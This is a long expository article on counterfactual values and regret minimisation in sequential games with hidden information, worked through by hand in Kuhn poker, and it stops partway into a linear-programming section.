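# Counterfactual Values in Sequential Games

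## Sequential games, hidden information and reach probabilities

A sequential game, also called an extensive-form game, models decisions that several parties make in turn, where some earlier events may be hidden from the party about to act. Poker is the usual example, and Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, adds negotiations and auctions. The counterfactual value of a decision in such a game is the sum of the payoffs that may follow, each weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents bring play there, ignoring how likely the player's own choices were to lead there. The idea became prominent in 2007, when Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, used it to compute strategies for simplified versions of Texas hold'em a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

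Defining the quantity exactly takes some vocabulary, and a poker game with three cards is enough to illustrate all of it.

### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a poker game small enough to solve completely. The deck has one Jack, one Queen and one King. Each player antes one chip. The dealer gives each of them one card, face down, and sets the third aside unseen. Player 1 then checks (stays in without betting) or bets one chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets one chip. A player facing a bet either folds, which forfeits the ante, or calls by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

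| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

The game has six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so there are thirty possible plays. This small game still allows bluffing (betting with a Jack) and what Kuhn called underbidding (checking with a King).

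### The tree and what each player can see

The game tree is a branching diagram of every possible hand. Each point in it is a history, the exact sequence of moves from the start, including the deal. Kuhn poker has 55 histories: the empty one before the deal, 24 at which a player must act, and 30 that end the hand. A history z that ends the game has a payoff u₁(z) for player 1 and u₂(z) for player 2. The dealer counts as an extra player, called chance, which has no payoff and moves with fixed, known probabilities. In Kuhn poker, each deal has probability 1/6.

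Neither player sees the whole history. When player 1 makes the opening move with the Queen, player 2 may hold the Jack or the King, and player 1 cannot tell which. Those two histories form an information set, which is a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. He may randomise, but he must use the same action probabilities at every history in the set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, each containing two histories. Player 1 has six because, with each of the three cards, he may have to make the opening move or answer a bet after checking. Player 2 also has six because, with each card, she may face a check or a bet.

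These sets depend on what the rules let each player see, so small changes to the rules change the sets. Farina considers a version in which the dealer tells player 1 what player 2 holds. Each of player 1's pairs then splits into single histories, and he always knows the exact state of the game, as a chess player does. In another version, player 2 may not look at her own card. She observes only a check or a bet, so her six sets merge into two, with six histories in each.

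The theory normally assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done. Formally, Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026) require in *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* that any two histories in one of a player's information sets contain the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. For example, Player 1, facing a bet with a Queen in hand, remembers both the card and having checked. According to *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019), every game that humans play has this property, and solving games without it is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them. However, designers sometimes make programs forget on purpose to save memory.

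### Strategies and the probability of a history

A pure strategy names one action at every information set. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, which the player draws once before the game begins. A behavioural strategy gives a probability to each action at each information set, and the player randomises separately at each set reached. From here on, "strategy" means a behavioural strategy. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, mixed and behavioural strategies can produce the same distributions over the ways a game ends, so in that case the restriction loses no generality.

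The behavioural form can also be much easier to read. In his poker paper, Kuhn first found twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1, each a lottery over whole plans. When he rewrote them as probabilities at each decision, they reduced to a single family with one parameter, g. Player 1 may bet a King at the start with any probability g, but that choice determines how often he must bluff with a Jack at the start (g/3) and how often he must call a bet after checking a Queen (g/3 + 1/3). Player 2 has only one optimal strategy. She bluffs with a Jack after a check one time in three, and calls a bet with a Queen one time in three. The remaining choices are what a sensible player would expect, such as never folding a King.

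Once both players have strategies, every history has a reach probability, the probability that play arrives at it. Suppose player 1, holding a Queen, checks with probability 3/4 and then calls a bet with probability 1/2. (This is poor play, but the numbers are convenient.) Suppose player 2 bluffs with a Jack one time in three. Let h be the history in which the dealer gives player 1 the Queen and player 2 the Jack, player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 1 calls. Multiplying along the branch gives

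π(h) = 1/6 × 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/48.

Now sort the same four numbers by who made the move. Chance contributes π_c(h) = 1/6, player 1 contributes π₁(h) = 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and player 2 contributes π₂(h) = 1/3. In general

π(h) = π_c(h) × π₁(h) × π₂(h),

with one more factor for each additional player. The factor π₁(h) is the probability that player 1 would make all of his own moves in h if everyone else's moves fell the right way. A player's expected payoff is the sum of π(z) × u(z) over all the histories z that end the game.

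One step earlier, player 1 must answer the bet. His information set contains two histories, one with the Jack in player 2's hand and one with the King. His own factor is 3/4 in both. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, explains that under perfect recall a player's own factor is always the same for every history in one of his information sets, because those histories contain the same earlier decisions by that player and so the same probabilities enter the product. We can therefore speak of player 1's own probability of reaching an information set I, written π₁(I). The rest of the product differs between the two histories. If player 2 always bets a King after a check, chance and player 2 together contribute 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 to the history with the Jack and 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 to the history with the King.

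### Playing well against an opponent

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

Kuhn poker is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games there is a strong case for playing an equilibrium strategy, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value on average against any opponent. In Kuhn poker the value for player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand, a disadvantage Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

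Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies falls short of this. It is what a best-responding opponent wins beyond the game's value, averaged over the two seats. If x is player 1's strategy and y is player 2's, the formula that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* amounts to

exploitability = ½ [ max over s of u₁(s, y) + max over t of u₂(x, t) ].

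The game's value does not appear because it counts once for each seat, with opposite signs, and cancels.

Suppose both players use equilibrium strategies, except that player 2 never bluffs. Player 1's best response is now to fold every Queen that faces a bet and to bet every King. Averaged over the deals, he makes −1 with a Jack, 0 with a Queen and 7/6 with a King, which comes to 1/18 per hand. Player 2 has only given up a bluff that she should make a third of the time with one card, but against a player who notices, her average win of 1/18 becomes an average loss of 1/18. A best response to player 1's strategy still earns 1/18, so the exploitability of the pair, which is the average of the two best-response values, is 1/18. Some papers, such as *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025), add the two values without halving and would report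 1/9 for the same pair, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

### Too many strategies to list

The textbook way to find an equilibrium is to list every pure strategy of each player, fill in a table of payoffs and solve the table. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, so 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn reduced player 1's count to 27 by merging strategies that differ only in how player 1 would answer a bet after checking with a card that player 1 always bets. This left a table of 27 rows and 64 columns, which Kuhn cut to eight rows and four columns by using what he called poker sense to remove strategies such as calling with a Jack.

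Poker intuition is of little help in larger games. Von Stengel points out in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* that a player with n information sets of two actions each has 2ⁿ pure strategies. Ten sets give 1,024 strategies, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Zinkevich and colleagues count about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in two-player limit Texas hold'em, and the simplified version they solved still had 57 million.

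Although this rules out writing the list down, some methods can still work with whole strategies. Farina calls the old belief that such methods were hopeless "actually unfounded", because at least one learning rule can be run over the full list implicitly in a reasonable time. Von Stengel describes an alternative, the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves and turns a two-player zero-sum game into a linear program about as large as the game tree. Zinkevich and colleagues judged that even this needed considerable extra machinery for poker, and they used repeated play instead.

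### Regret, and why it leads to equilibrium

Regret is how much more a fixed alternative would have earned over past rounds than the player's actual choices did. Neller and Lanctot (2013) illustrate it in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* with a game of rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who shows rock against paper loses the dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors.

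Over T rounds of a sequential game, let player 1 use the strategies x¹, …, xᵀ while player 2 uses y¹, …, yᵀ. Player 1's average regret is

R₁ = (1/T) × max over s of Σ [ u₁(s, yᵗ) − u₁(xᵗ, yᵗ) ],

where the sum runs over the rounds. The alternative s is a complete strategy, and it has to stay the same in every round. Player 2's average regret R₂ has the same form.

The other ingredient is the average strategy, which must weight each round's probabilities at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching that set in that round. Suppose that in round one player 1 always checks a Queen and always calls the bet that follows, and in round two he checks a Queen only a quarter of the time and never calls. An unweighted average would have him call half the time, which is wrong. The correct figure is (1 × 1 + ¼ × 0) / (1 + ¼) = 4/5, because most of his arrivals at that decision come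 from round one. As Rudolph and colleagues note, the weighted average behaves exactly as if the player picked one past round at random before each game and used that round's strategy to the end.

Zinkevich and colleagues call the next result well known: in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. The argument is short. Let a be player 1's average payoff over the T rounds, so that player 2's is −a, and write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies. Because ȳ behaves like a randomly chosen past strategy, any fixed s earns against ȳ exactly the average of what it would have earned over the rounds. Player 1's regret is below ε, so

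u₁(s, ȳ) < a + ε for every s.

By the same reasoning, u₂(x̄, t) < −a + ε for every t. Setting t = ȳ and changing the sign shows that player 1's payoff from the average strategies is more than a − ε. Switching would give him less than a + ε, so he would gain less than 2ε. The same argument shows that player 2 would also gain less than 2ε by switching. Adding the upper bounds a + ε and −a + ε and halving the sum shows that the exploitability is below ε.

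The argument uses the zero-sum assumption to cancel a and −a. It does not cover the last round's strategies, which may still fluctuate after the averages have settled. Neller and Lanctot say that people misunderstand this point most often. Researchers still rely on the result. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), for instance, applies it to games where both players move at once.

### Judging a single decision

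So it is enough to find a way of playing that drives average regret towards zero. But measuring regret means comparing whole strategies, and there are far too many to check one by one. A player can instead judge one decision at a time, but must then know what each available action is worth at that point.

Player 1 again holds a Queen and has checked, and player 2 has bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. The two cards were equally likely when dealt, but player 2 always bets a King and bets a Jack only with probability b, so after her bet the odds of Jack to King are b to 1. These odds follow from Bayes' rule, which, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes, gives the probabilities of the hidden histories under perfect recall. A call loses 2 if player 2 never bluffs and breaks even on average if she bluffs with every Jack. At b = 1/3, her equilibrium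 rate, a call loses 1 on average, the same as a fold.

Player 1's card, the chips in the pot and the moves he has seen are the same in all three cases. Only player 2's strategy differs, and player 1 can't see it. When two programs learn by playing each other, b changes from one round to the next, so the value of calling changes too.

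## The definition, with values computed by hand in Kuhn poker

Player 2's bluffing rate changes both what player 1 wins on average by calling with the Queen and how often player 1 faces a bet. The counterfactual value combines these two effects in one number.

### The formula

Take an information set I at which player 1 must act, and a history h inside it. The counterfactual reach of h is its reach probability without player 1's own factor:

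π₋₁(h) = π_c(h) × π₂(h).

Write π(ha → z) for the probability that play ends at z once it has reached h and player 1 has chosen action a. The counterfactual value of a at I is

v(I,a) = Σ π₋₁(h) × π(ha → z) × u₁(z),

where the sum runs over every history h in I and every ending z that can follow h and a. For a single h, the last two factors add up to the payoff player 1 can expect from a if the hidden cards are as they are in h. The first factor weights that payoff by how often chance and player 2 make h possible. The set as a whole has the value

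v(I) = Σ σ₁(I,a) × v(I,a),

where σ₁(I,a) is the probability that player 1's strategy gives to action a at I.

This formula leaves out Player 1's own moves before information set I but includes his moves after it, because π(ha → z) covers his later choices along with everyone else's. So v(I,a) measures the value of a given his strategy for later moves, and it can change when that strategy changes.

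The word "counterfactual" refers to the missing factor. Leaving it out is the same as setting it to 1, as if player 1 had done everything he could to reach I. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Game Representations*, describe this as a scenario in which the player always selects the actions that lead there. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of his own actions leads to I. To face a bet with the Queen, he must first check, so we imagine that he always checks a Queen, whatever his real strategy is. Once at I, he follows his real strategy.

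Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, define the value in words as the expected payoff if the player attempts to reach the set. The attempt can fail, since the dealer may give player 1 another card or player 2 may not bet. Hands that miss I add zero to the sum, so v(I,a) can be read as an average over all hands, including those that miss. By contrast, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that values in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, are normally conditional on having reached the state.

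Lisý (2018) explains in the lecture slides *Algorithmic Game Theory* that the player's own factor is left out because the player's belief can be undefined when the full reach probability is the weight. Suppose player 1 currently bets every Queen. Then he never faces a bet after checking one, and both histories in that information set have reach probability zero. He can't compare folding with calling there, which he needs to do to find out whether checking would be better. Without his own factor, the weights are the same as if he checked every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says this weighting keeps updates above zero at information sets that play rarely reaches. That is true when the player's own choices make the set rare. But if player 2 never bets after a check, the counterfactual reach is also zero, and every action at the set has value zero.

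### Two versions of the definition

Zinkevich and colleagues originally defined the quantity slightly differently. They divided the sum by the counterfactual reach of the whole set,

π₋₁(I) = Σ π₋₁(h), summed over the histories h in I,

and called the result counterfactual utility. Write it as U(I,a) for an action and U(I) for the set. It is the payoff expected once play has reached I, with no discount for how rarely that happens. They then put the weight back when they defined regret. In each round, the counterfactual regret for not having played a is

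π₋₁(I) × [ U(I,a) − U(I) ].

The multiplication cancels the division, so the regret is v(I,a) − v(I). *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) still uses the 2007 version and notes that, because of this cancellation, a program needs to compute the divisor only if someone wants the utility itself.

Most later papers use the product without dividing, including *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* and the work of Davis and colleagues. The 2007 paper also uses the product in its appendix, under a separate symbol. Both versions lead to the same regrets and therefore the same strategies, but the values differ by a factor of π₋₁(I), which can be tiny in a large game. From here on, "counterfactual value" means the product.

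### From one information set to the next

A practical advantage of the undivided version is that values at different points in the game add up without conversion. To see why, we can sort the endings that can follow action a at I by what happens to player 1 next. Either the game ends before he acts again, or he reaches another of his information sets, I′.

In the first case, only chance and player 2 move between ha and z. Their moves supply the whole of π(ha → z), so

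π₋₁(h) × π(ha → z) = π₋₁(z),

and the ending contributes π₋₁(z) × u₁(z).

In the second case, play passes through some history h′ in I′ on the way to z. Again only chance and player 2 move between ha and h′, so π₋₁(h) × π(ha → h′) = π₋₁(h′). The remaining factor is the probability of going from h′ to z, and the sum over all such h′ and z is the definition of v(I′). Perfect recall guarantees that every history in I′ came through I and a. Otherwise, v(I′) would include payoffs reached without playing a at I.

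Putting the two cases together gives

v(I,a) = Σ π₋₁(z) × u₁(z) + Σ v(I′),

where the first sum covers the endings that come before player 1's next decision and the second covers his possible next information sets. Liu, Li and Togelius (2020), in *Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning*, state and prove the same recursion.

The 2007 version multiplies each later value by the probability that I′ comes next once player 1 has chosen a at I. Zinkevich and colleagues use the fact that this probability times π₋₁(I) equals π₋₁(I′). In the product form, v(I′) already includes that multiplier. Lecture notes from MIT draw only the player's own decisions and the points at which he observes something, such as his card or the opponent's bet. The algorithm averages the values below a decision, weighted by his action probabilities, and adds the values below an observation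 because they already include the multiplier.

### One pass through the tree

A program can compute every counterfactual value for both players in one pass through the game tree. On the way down, it keeps separate reach factors for chance and each player. At each ending, it multiplies the payoff by the counterfactual reach, and it combines the results on the way back up.

Suppose every action in Kuhn poker has probability 1/2. Consider the branch where player 1 has the Queen, player 2 has the Jack, and the actions are check, bet, call. The chance factor is 1/6, the probability of this deal. Player 1's factor falls to 1/2 when he checks and to 1/4 when he calls. Player 2's falls to 1/2 when she bets. Player 1 wins 2 chips, and for his values the program leaves out his own factor of 1/4 and records 1/6 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/6. Player 2 loses 2 chips, and for her values the program leaves out her factor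 of 1/2 and records 1/6 × 1/4 × (−2) = −1/12.

As it moves up the tree, the program computes player 1's value at each history. Where he acts, it averages the action values, weighted by his strategy. Where chance or player 2 acts, it adds the branch values, because the terminal payoffs were already multiplied by the probabilities of those branches. For each action a at an information set I, it then sums the action's values over all histories in I to get v(I,a).

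Each pass visits every history once, so Kovařík and colleagues say its running time is proportional to the number of histories, which is 55 in Kuhn poker. The program of Zinkevich and colleagues, however, carried both players' probabilities down but passed unweighted payoffs back up, and multiplied by the opponent's probability only when it updated the regrets.

A pass can also process histories in groups. Kovařík and colleagues describe one that handles together all histories with the same public events, such as the same bets. They prove it is never slower, and in their test on part of a poker game it was much faster. They suspect many published speeds for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm that Zinkevich and colleagues built on these values, depend on this kind of shortcut. If so, those speeds are a poor guide to games such as blind chess, where the players share little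 public information.

The same pass can find a best response if the program adds up each action's values over all the histories in an information set before it picks the action with the larger total, because player 1 has to choose a single action for the whole set. When player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, choosing separately for each history would mean calling against the Jack and folding to the King, which is impossible without seeing player 2's card.

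### Kuhn poker with both players choosing at random

Suppose both players toss a coin at every decision. Player 1 has a Queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. His information set contains one history in which player 2 has the Jack and one in which she has the King. In each, the deal contributes 1/6 and player 2's bet contributes 1/2, so the counterfactual reach is 1/12, and the set's is 1/6. Folding loses 1 in both cases and calling wins 2 or loses 2:

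- v(I, fold) = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6
- v(I, call) = 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0

Since player 1 takes each action half the time, the information set has counterfactual value v(I) = −1/12. The counterfactual regret for not calling is 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12.

Now go back to the start of the hand, when player 1 has just looked at his Queen. Nobody has acted yet, so both deals have their full weight of 1/6. If he bets, player 2 folds half the time and gives him 1. When she calls, he wins 2 from the Jack and loses 2 to the King. His average is therefore 3/2 against the Jack and −1/2 against the King, and

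v(I, bet) = 1/6 × 3/2 + 1/6 × (−1/2) = 1/6.

If he checks and Player 2 also checks, he wins 1 from the Jack or loses 1 to the King, each with weight 1/12, so the two cancel. If she bets instead, he reaches the earlier information set, and the recursion lets us reuse its value of −1/12. So v(I, check) = 0 − 1/12 = −1/12.

All of that loss comes from his folding half the time. If he always called instead, which is his best reply there, the later set and checking would both be worth 0, and betting would still be better.

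Here are the values for all of player 1's decisions. The last column assumes that he responds optimally if he checks and player 2 bets.

| Card | Facing a bet: fold | Facing a bet: call | Opening: bet | Opening: check, coin toss later | Opening: check, best answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 | −5/12 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/12 | 0 |
| King | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

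The King shows how much a value can depend on the player's later choices. If a player with the King later tosses a coin to decide whether to fold, checking is worth half as much as betting, because he sometimes folds the best card in the deck. If he never folds it, checking and betting are equally good.

With the Jack, player 1 loses less on average by betting than by checking. A bluff wins 1 chip when player 2 folds and loses 2 when she calls. Because she decides by coin toss, she folds even a King half the time, so the bluff loses only half a chip on average. Checking and then folding to any bet always loses one chip.

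For each card, averaging the values of bet and check in the coin-toss column gives the value of the opening decision, which is −7/24 with the Jack, 1/24 with the Queen and 3/8 with the King. These add up to 1/8, which is what player 1 wins per hand on average when both players choose at random. The values can be added without weighting because each already includes the probability of being dealt that card, and because player 1 has made no earlier choice that could have kept him from reaching these decisions.

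### Best responses and exploitability

To find player 1's best response to this opponent, start with his last decisions and take the larger value each time. (Perfect recall ensures that such local choices produce a best strategy overall.) He bets the Jack and the Queen, and may do either with the King. This earns him

−1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/2

of a chip per hand.

Player 2 acts only after player 1's first move, which is a check or a bet with probability 1/2 each. Each of her six information sets therefore has counterfactual reach 1/6. The values below use player 2's payoffs.

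| Card | After a check: check | After a check: bet | After a bet: fold | After a bet: call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/12 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/12 | −1/6 | 0 |
| King | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

Her best response is to bet after every check, fold a Jack to a bet, and call with anything better. She earns −1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/4 after a check and −1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/6 after a bet, for a total of 5/12.

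The exploitability of random play is therefore

½ × (1/2 + 5/12) = 11/24 ≈ 0.4583.

In *BluffJAX*, a software library of games with hidden information, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report 0.4583 for random play in Kuhn poker. They note that this matches the figure from OpenSpiel, an older library. The agreement is a useful check on the hand calculation and shows that they halve the sum.

### When player 2 bluffs more or less often

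Now go back to the player 2 who, after a check, always bets a King and bets a Jack with probability b. When player 1 faces her bet with the Queen, the counterfactual reach is b/6 for the history with the Jack and 1/6 for the one with the King, so

- v(I, fold) = −(1 + b)/6
- v(I, call) = (2b − 2)/6

and calling beats folding by (3b − 1)/6. The difference is again zero at b = 1/3. Player 1 may then call as often as he likes without losing anything against this opponent, although how often he calls still affects whether player 2 wants to go on bluffing at that rate.

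Player 1 always loses one chip when he folds, but v(I, fold) falls from −1/6 when player 2 never bluffs to −1/3 when she bluffs with every Jack, because he then has to make the decision twice as often.

The same comparison works for an ante of s chips and a bet of t chips. Folding loses s, and calling wins or loses s + t, so calling is better by [(2s + t)b − t]/6. Player 1 is indifferent when b = t/(2s + t), which is the bluffing rate in Kuhn's solution for bets smaller than twice the ante. With a bigger bet, player 1 risks more by calling, so player 2 can bluff more often before calling becomes worthwhile.

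### Three kinds of value

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) compare the counterfactual value with two related quantities in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. The Q-value, standard in reinforcement learning, is an action's expected payoff given that play has reached the information set. The trajectory Q-value is the counterfactual value multiplied by the player's own probability of reaching that set.

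The link between the first two comes from the player's belief, meaning the probabilities he gives to the histories in I once he is there. By Bayes' rule, his belief in h is the reach probability of h divided by the total for the set. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, work through what happens next. Player 1's own factor, being the same throughout the set, cancels:

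belief in h = π₁(I) × π₋₁(h) / [ π₁(I) × π₋₁(I) ] = π₋₁(h) / π₋₁(I).

Beliefs are therefore counterfactual reach probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. When player 2 bluffs with a Jack one time in three, the two histories have counterfactual reach probabilities 1/18 and 1/6, so player 1 should believe that player 2 has the Jack with probability 1/4 and the King with probability 3/4.

The Q-value averages the payoff from each history using these beliefs. Since every belief has the same divisor,

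Q(I,a) = v(I,a) / π₋₁(I).

This is the same quantity as the counterfactual utility in the 2007 paper. The trajectory Q-value is π₁(I) × v(I,a), or equivalently π(I) × Q(I,a), where π(I) is the full probability of reaching the information set.

When both players toss coins, player 1 reaches the decision with the Queen against a bet with a factor of 1/2 of his own, because he has to check first. The three kinds of value there are:

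| | Weight on the Q-value | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual value | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Trajectory Q-value | 1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |

If player 1 starts betting every Queen, the trajectory Q-values fall to zero and the other two rows stay the same. If player 2 instead bets half as often with both cards, the Q-values stay the same, and the counterfactual and trajectory values halve. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that Q-values and counterfactual values are equal when there is only one player and no chance, since only the player's own actions then determine which states he reaches. The two differ most when chance or the opponents' actions make a state unlikely to be reached.

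In a given round, the weight at an information set is the same for every action. If it is positive, all three kinds of value rank the actions in the same order, so a player who only wants to know whether to call can use whichever is easiest to compute. Q-values and trajectory Q-values are easier to estimate from sampled games. Researchers disagree about which of the three a program should learn.

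### Adding values over sets and rounds

The choice matters when adding values from different information sets, because the weights differ from one term to the next and only counterfactual values can be added without rescaling. When both players toss coins, player 1's opening check with the Queen has a counterfactual value of −1/12, the sum of 0 from the showdown and −1/12 from the later decision. In Q-values, the later decision is worth −1/2, and player 1 must multiply that by the probability 1/2 that player 2 bets, which makes checking worth −1/4. In trajectory Q-values, the later decision is worth −1/24, and player 1 must divide that by his own probability of checking to get back to −1/12.

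Over several rounds, the three totals can even differ on which action is best. Suppose that in round one player 1 always checks a Queen and player 2 never bluffs. In round two he checks a Queen only a quarter of the time, and she bluffs with a Jack three quarters of the time. In both rounds she always bets a King after a check. The table shows how much better calling is than folding when player 1 holds a Queen and faces a bet.

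| | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | −1 | 5/7 | −2/7 |
| Counterfactual value | −1/6 | 5/24 | 1/24 |
| Trajectory Q-value | −1/6 | 5/96 | −11/96 |

The totals for the Q-value and the trajectory Q-value are higher for folding, while the counterfactual total is higher for calling. The counterfactual total is the right one for measuring regret, because always checking a Queen and calling was a better plan over both rounds than always checking it and folding. Player 2 bluffed with 3/8 of her Jacks on average, which is more than the 1/3 at which player 1 would be indifferent between the two plans. The counterfactual total also gives the exact size of the advantage, 1/24 of a chip over the two rounds.

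Q-values go wrong because they give both rounds equal weight, although player 2's extra bluffs made the decision more likely to come up in round two. Trajectory Q-values reduce round two's weight because player 1 himself seldom checked in it. Their total correctly measures what he would have gained by changing only his reply to the bet, while still checking as often as he did. But regret compares his play with a fixed strategy that may also change how often he checks, so the weights must exclude his own probability of checking.

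## Proofs that local choices add up to a whole strategy

Against an opponent who tossed a coin at every decision, player 1 found a best response by working backward from his last decisions and choosing the action with the larger counterfactual value each time. The same procedure works against any fixed strategy in any finite game with perfect recall. If the opponent's strategy changes from round to round, a player who keeps his regret low at every information set also keeps it low for the whole game, by a similar argument.

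### A fixed opponent

The recursion for v(I,a) adds r(I,a), the payoffs from endings that come before player 1's next decision, to the values v(I′) of his possible next information sets. While player 2's strategy stays the same, r(I,a) is constant for each action because it doesn't depend on player 1's own probabilities.

If player 1 never acts again after an information set I, then v(I,a) = r(I,a) for each action a, which his strategy cannot change. The value of the set, v(I), is the average of these constants weighted by his action probabilities, so it is largest when he always takes an action with the largest constant.

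At an earlier set I, suppose that his choices at all later sets already make every v(I′) as large as any strategy could. Under perfect recall, no decision of his can follow two different next sets I′, so he can maximise every v(I′) at once. Each v(I,a) is then a constant plus a sum of terms that are all at their maximum. Again he makes v(I) as large as possible by taking the action with the largest v(I,a).

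Repeating this step leads back to his first decisions. His own factor there is 1, so his expected payoff is the sum of v(I) over those first sets, plus a constant for any endings reached without him acting. Each term is at its maximum, so the strategy is a best response. It also maximises v(I) at sets it avoids, which makes it a counterfactual best response.

For an example, let player 2 use her equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, bluffing with a Jack and calling with a Queen one time in three. Working backwards gives player 1 these values:

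| Card | Facing a bet: fold | Facing a bet: call | Opening: bet | Opening: check, best answer later | Larger opening value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −2/9 | −2/9 | −1/6 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| King | −1/18 | 1/9 | 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

The last column adds up to −1/18, the value of the game. Player 1's actions tie at three decisions: opening with a Jack, opening with a King, and answering a bet with a Queen. Kuhn's solution lets him randomise at exactly these decisions. Any way of breaking the ties gives him a best response to this player 2, but most would give her a reason to change her strategy. Backward induction against a fixed opponent therefore can't find an equilibrium by itself.

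### The one-shot deviation principle

Economists call a close relative of this argument the one-shot deviation principle. In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. It also applies to games because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary maximisation problem.

When information is hidden, a player also needs beliefs about which history he is in. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, proved the principle for strategies paired with beliefs. If a player cannot gain by changing his play at any single information set, he cannot gain by changing it at several, provided his beliefs at different sets are consistent with each other. Perea later proved, in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, that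 a condition called updating consistency is both sufficient and necessary for the principle to hold. Roughly, a player's belief at a later set must follow by Bayes' rule from his belief at an earlier one whenever the earlier belief allows him to reach the later set.

*Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives an example in which local choices don't add up to an optimal strategy because a player's beliefs at his second decision contradict those at his first. Changing his second action would lower his payoff from 2 to 0 according to his beliefs at the second decision, but raise it from 1 to 2 according to his beliefs at the first. He sees no reason to change either action when he comes to it, even though he can see a better plan from the first decision.

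Counterfactual values rule out this kind of conflict. The weight on a later history is the weight on the earlier one multiplied by the probabilities of the moves that chance and player 2 make in between, so the beliefs at the two sets agree with Bayes' rule. Player 1 can therefore check a strategy in Kuhn poker by comparing two actions at each of his six information sets, instead of comparing the strategy with all 64 pure strategies. Where the counterfactual reach is zero, the induction leaves the choice open.

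### The same numbers in a linear program

To find an equilibrium, both players' strategies have to vary, and the sequence form that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s makes this manageable. It replaces action probabilities with sequence probabilities. For player 1,

x(I,a) = π₁(I) × σ₁(I,a),

which is the probability that he makes all his own moves up to and including a, if everyone else's moves fall the right way. With the Queen he has four of these, and they must satisfy

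x(bet) + x(check) = 1,
x(fold) + x(call) = x(check),

where fold and call are his answers to a bet after checking. Waugh and Bagnell, in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, describe the general rule as a flow: the probability leaving an information set equals the player's probability of playing to reach it.

His expected payoff is now the sum of r(I,a) × x(I,a) over all his sets and actions, because each ending counts once, at his last move before it. (A constant again covers any endings at which he never acts.) When player 2 tosses coins, the Queen contributes

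1/6 × x(bet) + 0 × x(check) − 1/6 × x(fold) + 0 × x(call).

If player 1 also chooses by coin toss, this is 1/12 − 1/24 = 1/24, the value that the pass through the tree gave for his opening decision with the Queen. Written with action probabilities, the third term would contain his probability of checking multiplied by his probability of folding. Sequence probabilities remove such products, so the payoff is linear and a best response can be found by linear programming.

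Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual has a variable w(I) for each of player 1's information sets. The aim is to make the sum of w(I) over his first sets as small as possible, subject to

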